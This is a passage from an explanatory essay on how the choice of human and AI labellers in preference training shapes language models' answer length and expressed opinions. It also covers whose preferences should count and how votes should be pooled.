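Raters differ in how they treat length. As described earlier, GPT-4 preferred an ordinary answer to one pasted three times. Hu and colleagues got similar results with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but the 8-billion-parameter version was much more likely to prefer the pasted answer. A developer who chose the smaller model to save money would be rewarding pure repetition. *REPA* (2025), a study of Russian-language answers, found that one AI judge picked the longer answer up to 57% of the time,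 depending on which quality it was judging, while two others did so less than 40% of the time.

AI raters don't always favour longer answers more than people do. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a comparison of human and AI judgements in several languages, the AI raters picked the longer answer about 60% of the time when it had 40 to 100 extra words, and people picked it slightly more often. This preference weakened for both once the difference passed 100 words, perhaps because the longest answers contained gibberish.

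Even a rater that has learned people's preferences perfectly can exaggerate them. Suppose it correctly predicts that 60% of people would choose the longer answer about the shirt. If the developer records that probability, the score gap stays at 0.405. But if the developer has the rater pick a single winner, it will pick the longer answer every time, so the recorded preference rises from 60% to 100% before reinforcement learning starts.

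### Whose opinions the models express

Most research on whether labellers influence models has looked at opinions rather than length. In the best-known early study, published in 2023, Santurkar and colleagues tested models from OpenAI and other companies on OpinionQA, a set of questions from American opinion surveys. They compared the models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups. According to Chalkidis's summary, models were closest to people with low incomes and moderate views before preference training, and to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes after it.

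The political shift in the models' answers could have come from their labellers' politics, but it could also have come from researchers' instructions or from the example answers that the models learned to imitate. The labellers for InstructGPT were well educated, which fits the first explanation, but most of those who answered OpenAI's survey weren't American.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, looked at the reward models themselves. Elle gave seven public ones the OpinionQA questions with each possible reply, turned the scores for the replies into shares that add up to one, and compared these with the shares in each group of people. For replies that run in order, such as "not at all" to "very much", the measure was:

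alignment = 1 − (distance between the two sets of shares / greatest possible distance)

The distance is how far people would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one set of shares into the other. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

The reward models differed a good deal in how well they matched people overall, but the order of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best-matched groups included Southerners and people with less formal education. OpinionQA had found nearly the reverse for finished models, so these reward models can't easily explain the earlier shift.

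The measure may itself favour groups with mixed views, because a reward model that scores all replies equally would seem closer to them than to groups whose members agree. If a question has four replies, such a model gives each 25%. Its alignment would be 0.83 with a group that splits 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, but 0.50 with a group whose members all give the last reply. Elle found poorer matches for people with more extreme politics and for some religious groups. The consistent ranking might reflect shared training data, or it might partly reflect how evenly each group divides.

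*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on people's choices between answers, which is closer to their intended use. It measured how often each of nine models gave the higher score to the answer a PRISM participant had chosen, then compared the groups whose choices the models matched most and least often.

| Characteristic | Gap between best- and worst-matched groups (percentage points) |
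|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 |
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 |

Each range runs from the reward model with the smallest gap to the one with the largest. Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps may arise because labelling work is concentrated in a few regions where people speak good English and wages are low. They also cite a 2024 study by Ryan and colleagues, which found that preference training improved models' performance more for users in some places than in others.

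The gaps are real for most of these reward models, but their size is hard to interpret. The difference between the best and worst groups tends to grow when there are more groups and some are small, which may be why religion shows the largest gap. In one reward model, the gap was 10.0 points for religion and 7.3 for location, yet the statistical evidence for the location gap was far stronger. PRISM participants also wrote their own prompts, so if people in one region asked about subjects on which the answers were nearly equal, any reward model would match their preferences less often, whoever its labellers were.

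Xu and colleagues propose that developers choose labellers the way pollsters choose a sample, by defining the population the model is for, recruiting from every part of it, and giving more weight to groups that are still under-represented. Suppose 80% of a pool is under 35 and picks the longer answer 65% of the time, while the rest pick it 45% of the time. The longer answer gets 61% of the votes. If half of the users are under 35, reweighting the votes to match would lower its share to 55%. With β at 0.1, the policy would then write the longer answer 88% of the time instead of 99%.

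Those figures are invented, and the method works only if the groups differ in how much they like length. The PRISM results suggest they may not, since demographics didn't help to predict people's ratings. A pool of labellers that matched the public in age and nationality would be fairer in other ways, but there is little reason to expect a model trained on its ratings to give shorter answers.

### Removing inconsistent labellers

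Researchers can also change the pool by removing people from it. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had scored the same or very similar material differently. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings by the same person differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were, 240 of 673 pairs did.

Some of these people probably had no opinion to express. On three occasions, one PRISM participant saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, and scored the replies 10, 50 and 100. In other cases, people seem to have formed an opinion on the spot. Psychologists have long argued that people often have no existing preference and build one from whatever the question brings to mind. A participant twice rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, giving it 87 and 54, perhaps because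 it looked balanced the first time and evasive the second.

The same could happen with length, even for one labeller on different days. They may prefer the long answer just after noticing that the short one about the shirt omits wool, but prefer the short one just after scrolling past six paragraphs.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that in PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. If inconsistency were only random error, removing those raters would not shift the ratings so strongly in one direction.

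The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who scores nearly every request between 90 and 100 can't differ from their own earlier score by 15 points, however little thought they give it. Severe raters may therefore look consistent only because their scores are already near the top of the scale. In that case, removing the other raters would make the pool harsher without making it more reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether such filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that age, politics and personality barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer couldn't use them to screen out inconsistent raters when hiring.

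Filtering labellers by consistency could easily strengthen the preference for longer answers. In the earlier example, 20 people always pick the longer answer and the other 80 choose at random, which gives the longer answer 60% of the votes. The 20 are perfectly consistent, so removing the 80 would raise that share to 100%. A labeller who follows a simple rule, such as "pick the one with more in it", will pass a consistency test more easily than one who reads both answers and finds the choice difficult.

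### Pool, instructions or pretraining?

A developer who wants shorter answers needs to know which of these influences to change. Replacing labellers with similar people seems to make little difference. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of contractors left out of the training data almost as well as those of contractors included in it. But all of these contractors had passed the same screening and read the same instructions, so the test provides little evidence about a very different pool.

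The evidence that the whole set of comparisons matters is better. Two of the reward models that Li and colleagues tested, RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7B, started from the same pretrained model but were trained on different preference data. RM-Mistral-7B had a gap of 8.1 points between locations and 3.5 between levels of education. For Eurus-RM-7B, the gaps were 5.1 and 5.5. Pretraining can't explain these differences. The labellers might, but so might the prompts and answers, which also differed.

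Instructions can change what labellers choose. Anthropic had workers pick the more helpful answer in one set of conversations. In another set, it had them try to provoke the model and pick the more harmful answer. The company blamed this arrangement for some of its difficulty in training a model that was both helpful and harmless. But these two tasks were very different, and Ouyang and colleagues called for research on how smaller changes in the wording of instructions affect a model.

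Xu and colleagues think that pretraining probably influences political opinions more than preference data does. The similar rankings in Elle's study fit that view, though the measure may explain some of the similarity. For length, the evidence suggests that preference data has more influence. Without changing pretraining, Singhal and colleagues more than doubled the length of one model's answers on WebGPT through reinforcement learning alone, and shortened another's by balancing its comparisons.

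It is still uncertain how much of that effect depends on who made the comparisons. To find out, a developer could have crowd workers and specialists judge the same pairs of answers. Half of each group would choose the answer they preferred, and the other half would also have to penalize unnecessary material. Training the same starting model on each of the four sets of votes would separate the effect of the people from the effect of the instruction. The instruction would probably change the length of the answers more than the choice of labellers would, because it applies to every labeller, whereas the two groups' preferences for length probably overlap a great deal.

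## Whose preferences should count, and as what

A developer should choose labellers based on how their votes will be used. Suppose 60 of 100 labellers prefer the 300-word answer about the shirt, but the model's designers read both answers and think the longer one is padded. Whether the designers may ignore the vote depends on what they asked the labellers to do.

Coyne describes three roles for labellers. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can supply evidence about facts, including what a community thinks. Or they can have the authority to decide how the model behaves, because they represent the people it affects.

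### Extending the designers' judgement

Labellers who extend the designers' judgement try to choose as the designers would. The argument for this role is that a company puts its name to whatever its model writes, so it has a stake in the model's style. If the company also makes the decisions, everyone knows whom to hold responsible.

The developer should then recruit people who are likely to share the designers' judgement, test them on comparisons the designers have already marked, and drop those who often disagree with the designers. Recording only the majority's choice on each pair does little harm, because all the labellers are trying to judge as the designers would and their disagreements are mostly errors. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category, citing how OpenAI screened its contractors and Ouyang and colleagues' statement that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers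 designing this study".

On this view, the designers may overrule the 60 labellers simply because they disagree with them. But overruling one vote achieves little, because the same labellers have presumably made the same choice in thousands of pairs that no designer will read. The designers noticed the padding here because they happened to read these two answers. To fix this more widely, they would have to rewrite the instructions or replace the labellers.

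An obvious objection is that this leaves a few unelected people to decide how an assistant talks to everyone. Coyne accepts that extension risks elitism and paternalism but replies that questions of style have no correct answer and outsiders have no standing to demand one. That reply works better for tone than for length, because a long answer takes up readers' time, and they have a reasonable claim to a say in how a company uses it.

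Coyne also allows for designers who aim to give customers what they like. That aim requires them to set their own taste aside, so they would have to treat the vote as evidence even if they find the answer padded.

### Supplying evidence

The argument for treating votes as evidence is that voters may know something designers don't, and it would be irrational for designers to ignore them. What this requires of designers depends on which fact the votes are meant to help establish.

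If the question is whether peroxide damages silk, the developer should recruit people who know about fabrics, and can reasonably expect them to agree. Taking the majority's answer makes sense because of Condorcet's jury theorem. If each labeller is right 60% of the time and they judge independently, the majority of 101 labellers will be right about 98% of the time. But if most labellers mistake length for accuracy, so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 2% of the time.

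To find out what users like, a developer needs a representative sample and should keep the vote shares, because disagreement among users is part of what is being measured. Screening labellers for agreement with the designers would make the sample unrepresentative. The sample also needs to be large enough, since with 100 randomly chosen labellers, a 60% vote has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the true share could be as low as 50%.

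The designers may therefore discount the vote if they have better evidence. They might have found that readers of the long answer often miss the warning about the dryer, or that most users ask for something shorter after reading it. Their own impression that the answer is padded is evidence too, but they have read thousands of chatbot answers and may be unusually tired of them.

Coyne accepts that votes are unsuitable as evidence where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the question. Someone might object that padding is such a matter of taste, but several facts about length don't depend on taste, such as whether a paragraph repeats an earlier one and whether readers got the stain out. A developer has to say which of these facts the vote is meant to measure. Otherwise the designers can call the labellers mistaken whenever the two groups disagree, and the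 labellers are back to extending the designers' judgement.

### Holding authority

A vote can also count because of who cast it. People accept the result of a fair election even when they think the voters chose badly, and Coyne argues that a group of labellers could have a modest version of this authority, as a "mini-legislature". A single labeller has no such authority, but a group can acquire it if the developer selects its members at random, or so that they represent the population, and agrees in advance to be bound by their decisions.

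Tests of agreement don't suit representatives, who are supposed to bring their own views. How to combine their votes is a question of fairness. Majority rule is the usual starting point, but Coyne notes that some philosophers doubt it and that a developer may have reason to give minority groups extra weight.

If the 100 labellers have the authority to decide, the designers must accept the long answer even though they think it is padded. They could still refuse a result that no reasonable person would call helpful, or one that broke a rule they had announced beforehand, such as a requirement that every answer include the warning about the dryer.

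Majority rule is harder to justify to the losing side when the question is answer length. As Coyne explains, people have more reason to accept losing a vote when they vote on many issues, because they may win the next one. But someone who always wants short answers will lose much the same vote every time.

Coyne argues that labellers can have authority over developers, even though developers hire them and write their questions, because organisations do hand over power in this way. Governments, for example, set up independent agencies that supervise them. This shows that the arrangement is possible, but a government publicly gives up some control when it creates an agency, while Coyne concedes that developers seldom consent explicitly to labellers' authority.

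Coyne's research examples show how much depends on that consent. In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues published in 2022, a system models each labeller separately, and the developer decides which groups sit on the jury and in what proportion. This makes the choice of people explicit, but a developer who can change the jury after seeing the verdict still has authority over the result.

### Claiming one role while practising another

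Suppose the company keeps the long answer and tells its critics that people prefer it. If it hired only labellers who agreed with its researchers, the vote mostly reflects the researchers' taste. Coyne calls this misattribution and warns that it can become "responsibility laundering". The company appears to have passed part of the responsibility to the labellers, or to the public they supposedly represent, while keeping most of the control.

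A critic of long answers then has nobody to argue with, because the designers point to the labellers' votes, the labellers say they followed instructions, and the public never took part. If the company had said that its designers like thorough answers, the critic could at least have argued with them.

The roles of authority and evidence can legitimately be combined, because they can support each other. A court jury, for example, has authority partly because its members are drawn at random from the public and partly because its verdicts tend to be right. Authority can't be combined with extension in this way, because selecting labellers for agreement destroys the independence that would give them authority.

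Labellers may not know which role they have either. OpenAI asked its InstructGPT contractors to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that such an instruction leaves labellers unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own opinion. Of the 60 who chose the long answer about the shirt, some may have been guessing what the company wanted, some may have been guessing what a typical user would like, and some may have preferred it themselves. Their total would then be hard to defend as extension, evidence or authority.

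Developers sometimes shorten answers deliberately. In May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to give "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses", which it presented as an improvement in style and quality (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Users may have asked for the change, or the designers may have disliked the old style. A reader who wants to challenge the update would need to know whether it reflects the preferences of users or designers.

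### Is a preference a reason to supply it?

All three roles leave open whether a model should give people the length they choose. The simplest argument that it should can be set out in four steps:

1. A vote for the longer answer shows that the voter prefers it.
2. Getting what they prefer is, other things being equal, good for a person.
3. An assistant should do what is good for its users, unless this harms someone else.
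4. An assistant therefore has a reason to give longer answers to people who vote for them.

The argument is attractive for its modesty, since developers need only a record of what people pick, not a theory of what makes an answer good. It also has a plausible defence, which is that we usually let adults choose their own books and meals without asking them to prove the choice is good for them.

A vote for an answer is weaker evidence of preference than it seems, because the voter may be mistaken. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people took length as a sign of accuracy. Someone who chooses the 300-word answer for that reason wants a reliable answer but has misjudged which one is reliable.

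The economist John Harsanyi dealt with such cases by distinguishing the preferences people show from their true preferences. In a 1977 essay, he defined true preferences as those people would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. On this view, a developer may discount the preference of someone who took length as a sign of accuracy. But informed preferences can also favour long answers, so the developer should still count the preference of someone who knows that the passage on wine pigments won't help with the shirt and enjoys it anyway.

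The philosopher Robert Goodin went further in 1986, arguing that people making a collective decision may "launder" preferences by leaving some out before adding up the rest. One reason to do this is that people may not want all their own preferences to count. Lambert cites a related point by the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote in 1984 that people have preferences about their preferences. For example, a user might always pick the fuller answer and still wish they spent less time reading.

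### Choices that people regret

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan modeled that kind of conflict mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, a media platform wants to make its users happy but observes only how much they use it, and the users make choices in the moment that conflict with what they want overall. People can have long sessions from which they gain very little, and a series of changes can steadily raise use until people abruptly quit.

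In this model, more use of a platform can be a good or a bad sign, depending on how the platform has changed its content. The same could be true of votes for longer answers. Suppose that reading an extra paragraph properly takes effort equivalent to 0.2 units of benefit, while skimming it takes 0.05. A paragraph with a second way to remove the stain is worth 0.5 to the reader, and a paragraph on the history of bleach is worth 0.1. A voter who skims will favour adding either one, so votes would rise in both cases, but someone who reads the answer properly gains 0.3 from the extra method and loses 0.1 on the history.

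Kleinberg and colleagues were writing about media platforms, where one item leads to the next. But a person who asks a model about a stain usually leaves once they have the answer. Momentary choice is therefore probably a smaller problem for the length of a single answer than for an endless feed. The problem could grow if a model learned to end each answer in a way that invites another question.

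### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the usual preference-based approach to AI alignment. They dispute three assumptions they see behind it: that preferences represent human values adequately, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible, and that AI systems should follow the preferences of one or more people. They argue that an AI system should instead meet standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate and agree on the standards.

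We judge pharmacists by whether they hand over the right medicine, mention the dangerous interactions and answer questions. Customers may like a pharmacist who talks for ten minutes, but how long they talk is up to the pharmacist and the customer. Similarly, a good assistant would have to include the warning about the dryer, whether or not labellers voted for it, but would have no general duty to be long or short.

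This approach explains why a model should include a warning that most voters would find dull, which the preference view struggles to do. Its weakness is that people still bring their preferences to negotiating the standards. If the stakeholders disagree about how thorough an assistant should be, they will need a vote or a compromise, which brings back the problems of pooling preferences. But they would at least be discussing the general rule and the reasons for it, instead of picking between two answers on a screen.

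### Who may say that users are wrong?

Anyone who wants to correct a preference can be accused of paternalism. If 60 people in 100 prefer the longer answer, it seems presumptuous for a few designers to tell them they would be happier with a shorter one.

The charge is strongest when the designers dispute a taste, because people can hardly be wrong about which answer they enjoyed reading. They can, however, misjudge whether an answer is accurate, or how long they will need to find the right step while holding a wet shirt. A developer who corrects for such mistakes still serves the user's aim of getting the shirt clean. But since votes don't show people's reasons, a correction meant for mistakes will also override some tastes.

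Developers also have their own interests in how long answers are. OpenAI tells its business customers that they pay by the token and can save money with shorter responses, so the company earns more when those customers' models write more. On a free or flat-rate chat service, longer answers probably cost it more. A company that says its users would be better off with shorter or longer answers should therefore have evidence from those users.

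Both companies that publish detailed principles for their models try to avoid paternalism while allowing for users' longer-term interests. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* asks the model to care about people's long-term wellbeing and accepts only the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", which is close to Harsanyi's test. It also calls paternalism and moralising disrespectful. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post about OpenAI's public rules for model behaviour, commits the company to optimising responses for the user's benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", a commitment that still requires someone to decide which time is beneficial.

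A developer who is only setting a default has a good reply to the charge. A model has to write an answer of some length before the user has expressed any wish, so a long default imposes a judgement just as a short one does. Neither takes away much freedom if the user can change it with one sentence. Users may still not know to ask for some things, such as the warning about wool, which is a reason to keep important warnings at any length and let the rest of the answer vary.

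### What each arrangement treats as fair

A majority default treats people fairly by counting each vote equally. In the earlier case of two firm camps, if the model can't tell them apart, always writing the long answer pleases 60 people in 100. Writing it at random 60% of the time sounds more proportional but pleases only 52 on average (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). The majority default therefore satisfies more people, while the random choice sometimes gives the minority the answer it prefers. Coyne's roles matter here too. The pooled training described earlier can turn a 60% vote into long answers 98% of the time, which comes close to carrying out a majority's decision but badly misrepresents a divided public.

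Whether a majority default is legitimate also depends on who voted. Most arena voters and contractors never agreed to set a rule for anyone else, and nobody chose them to represent other users. What most of them prefer is a reasonable guess at what people want, but a developer should abandon it when there is better evidence.

Using a representative panel means defining fairness as an equal chance of taking part. Anthropic (2023) asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, to help write rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They agreed on most statements, although the software found two groups with different opinions. Anthropic turned the results into 75 principles for training a model. The first principles on the list are about danger, hatred and honesty. People can judge such rules in the abstract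 more easily than they can say how many words an answer should have.

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes choosing the model's answers by vote. The method learns a small reward model for each participant. A language model writes several candidate answers, a jury of these reward models ranks them, and a stated voting rule picks the winner. Freedman's main choice is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-choice votes. Adding near-copies of an answer doesn't change the result, so a model couldn't help long answers win by writing more of them. In the earlier example of 51 people against 49, this rule would choose the short answer, while Borda count chose the long one.

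In tests with simulated people, Freedman found that both the choice of jurors and the voting rule could change the outcome substantially. Someone still has to choose the rule, but an explicit vote lets outsiders see it and object to it. The jury can also change as values change, because adding a person means learning only a few numbers about them.

Another approach is to give extra attention to the people whom a system serves worst. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who uses an AI model to predict how each person would vote and can afford to ask for only some of the real votes. They give each person a score, U, which is 1 minus the average squared error of the predictions about them. The value of asking someone for one more vote is then roughly proportional to:

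expected reduction in error × the person's priority × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

The number ρ sets how much the developer favours people whom the model predicts badly. At ρ = 1, everyone with the same priority counts equally. One of the main settings is ρ = −5. Someone whose preferences the model predicts no better than a coin toss has a U of 0.75. If a vote from this person and a vote from someone with a U of 0.95 remove the same amount of error, the first counts about 2.4 times as much.

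With real votes on 20% of comparisons and extra priority for a chosen group, the method recovered 75–86% of the average gap in predictive performance between training on AI labels alone and training entirely on correct labels. The training tests used synthetic preferences, and none of the work examined length. The method addresses unfairness in how well users' preferences are predicted. But a developer may correctly predict that a user wants short answers and still give them long ones because the majority prefers those. To help that user, the developer would have to change how the model uses preferences as well as how it collects them.

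### Written principles and public input

With written principles, fairness comes from publishing the rules so that people can criticise them and hold the company to them. The principles can come from the public, as in Anthropic's experiment, but companies usually write them. Anthropic's staff wrote its current constitution, with contributions from several Claude models. At OpenAI, anyone on the staff can propose changes to the Model Spec, and a group from several departments approves them. Coyne describes training on such principles as a mixture of roles, because designers choose the rules and the model interprets them using what it learned from a great deal of human writing.

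OpenAI has also compared its rules with public opinion. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four answers to each. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The largest disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

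In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence. Researchers and AI models turned the participants' rankings into proposed rules, and OpenAI reviewed these internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with the participants, and it acknowledges that a partly automated process may not provide enough legitimacy. This account honestly describes a consultation. OpenAI would be misattributing the decisions only if it later said that the public had made them.

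The exercise provides little evidence about preferences for length, because OpenAI chose prompts on sensitive subjects where people might disagree about values. But participants ranked whole answers, so some may have favoured an answer because it was fuller. A rule inferred from their rankings could then have reflected a taste for detail rather than a view about politics.

Written principles have covered length only briefly. The first version of the Model Spec, summarised in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* in 2024, included the default "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". Both camps in the shirt example could accept that sentence. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI said that giving users the information they need to make informed decisions can reduce the harm from a model's errors, which is sometimes a reason to write more. OpenAI revised the document again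 in August 2026, and the summary in its *Model Release Notes* lists changes about teenagers, false premises and the limits of models, but none about length.

In its constitution, Anthropic generally favours good judgement over fixed rules, and its examples show how this applies to length. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, so offering only one could be taking the request too literally. Anthropic also doesn't want the model to add warnings and caveats that serve no purpose. In both cases the model has to work out how much the person wants. This is sensible, but the model's judgement will depend a good deal on what it learned from labellers about how much people usually want.

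### Does length need a collective decision?

Most answers probably don't need to be the same length for everyone. The length of an answer about a stain affects almost nobody except the person reading it, and a model can easily write a different length for each user. Fairness here can mean giving each person what they ask for. If 40 people in 100 want short answers, they can have them without persuading the other 60. OpenAI's rules already let users and developers change the tone, depth and format of answers, and they allow style to shift with the conversation even without an explicit request.

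Even with personal settings, the developer still has to pick a default for people who never change anything, and to train a model that can write both good short answers and good long ones. For the default, evidence of what users like after they have used an answer seems a better guide than a panel or the designers' taste, since a mistake does each reader little harm and they can correct it. Coyne's main recommendation would help. Helpfulness combines several qualities, including correctness and verbosity, so a developer could collect separate judgements of each. Experts could check the advice about peroxide while ordinary users judged the length. The developer would then have to decide how much each quality counts, but training on a single overall vote also sets those weights, without anyone seeing them.

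Contested values are harder to leave to each user because the results affect other people. If every user could choose which account of an election their assistant supported, their choices would also affect people who chose differently. Coyne's example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. The question has a factual answer, but Coyne thinks the decision to answer or refuse calls for democratic input. OpenAI similarly treats truthfulness and objectivity as more than style, and lets users depart from them only by explicit instruction.

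Both kinds of question arise when someone asks for a short answer on a disputed subject. Cutting the advice about the shirt from 300 words to 60 means dropping two methods and some chemistry, but the same cut to an answer about abortion means deciding which arguments to leave out. A user who chose "brief" has not said which.
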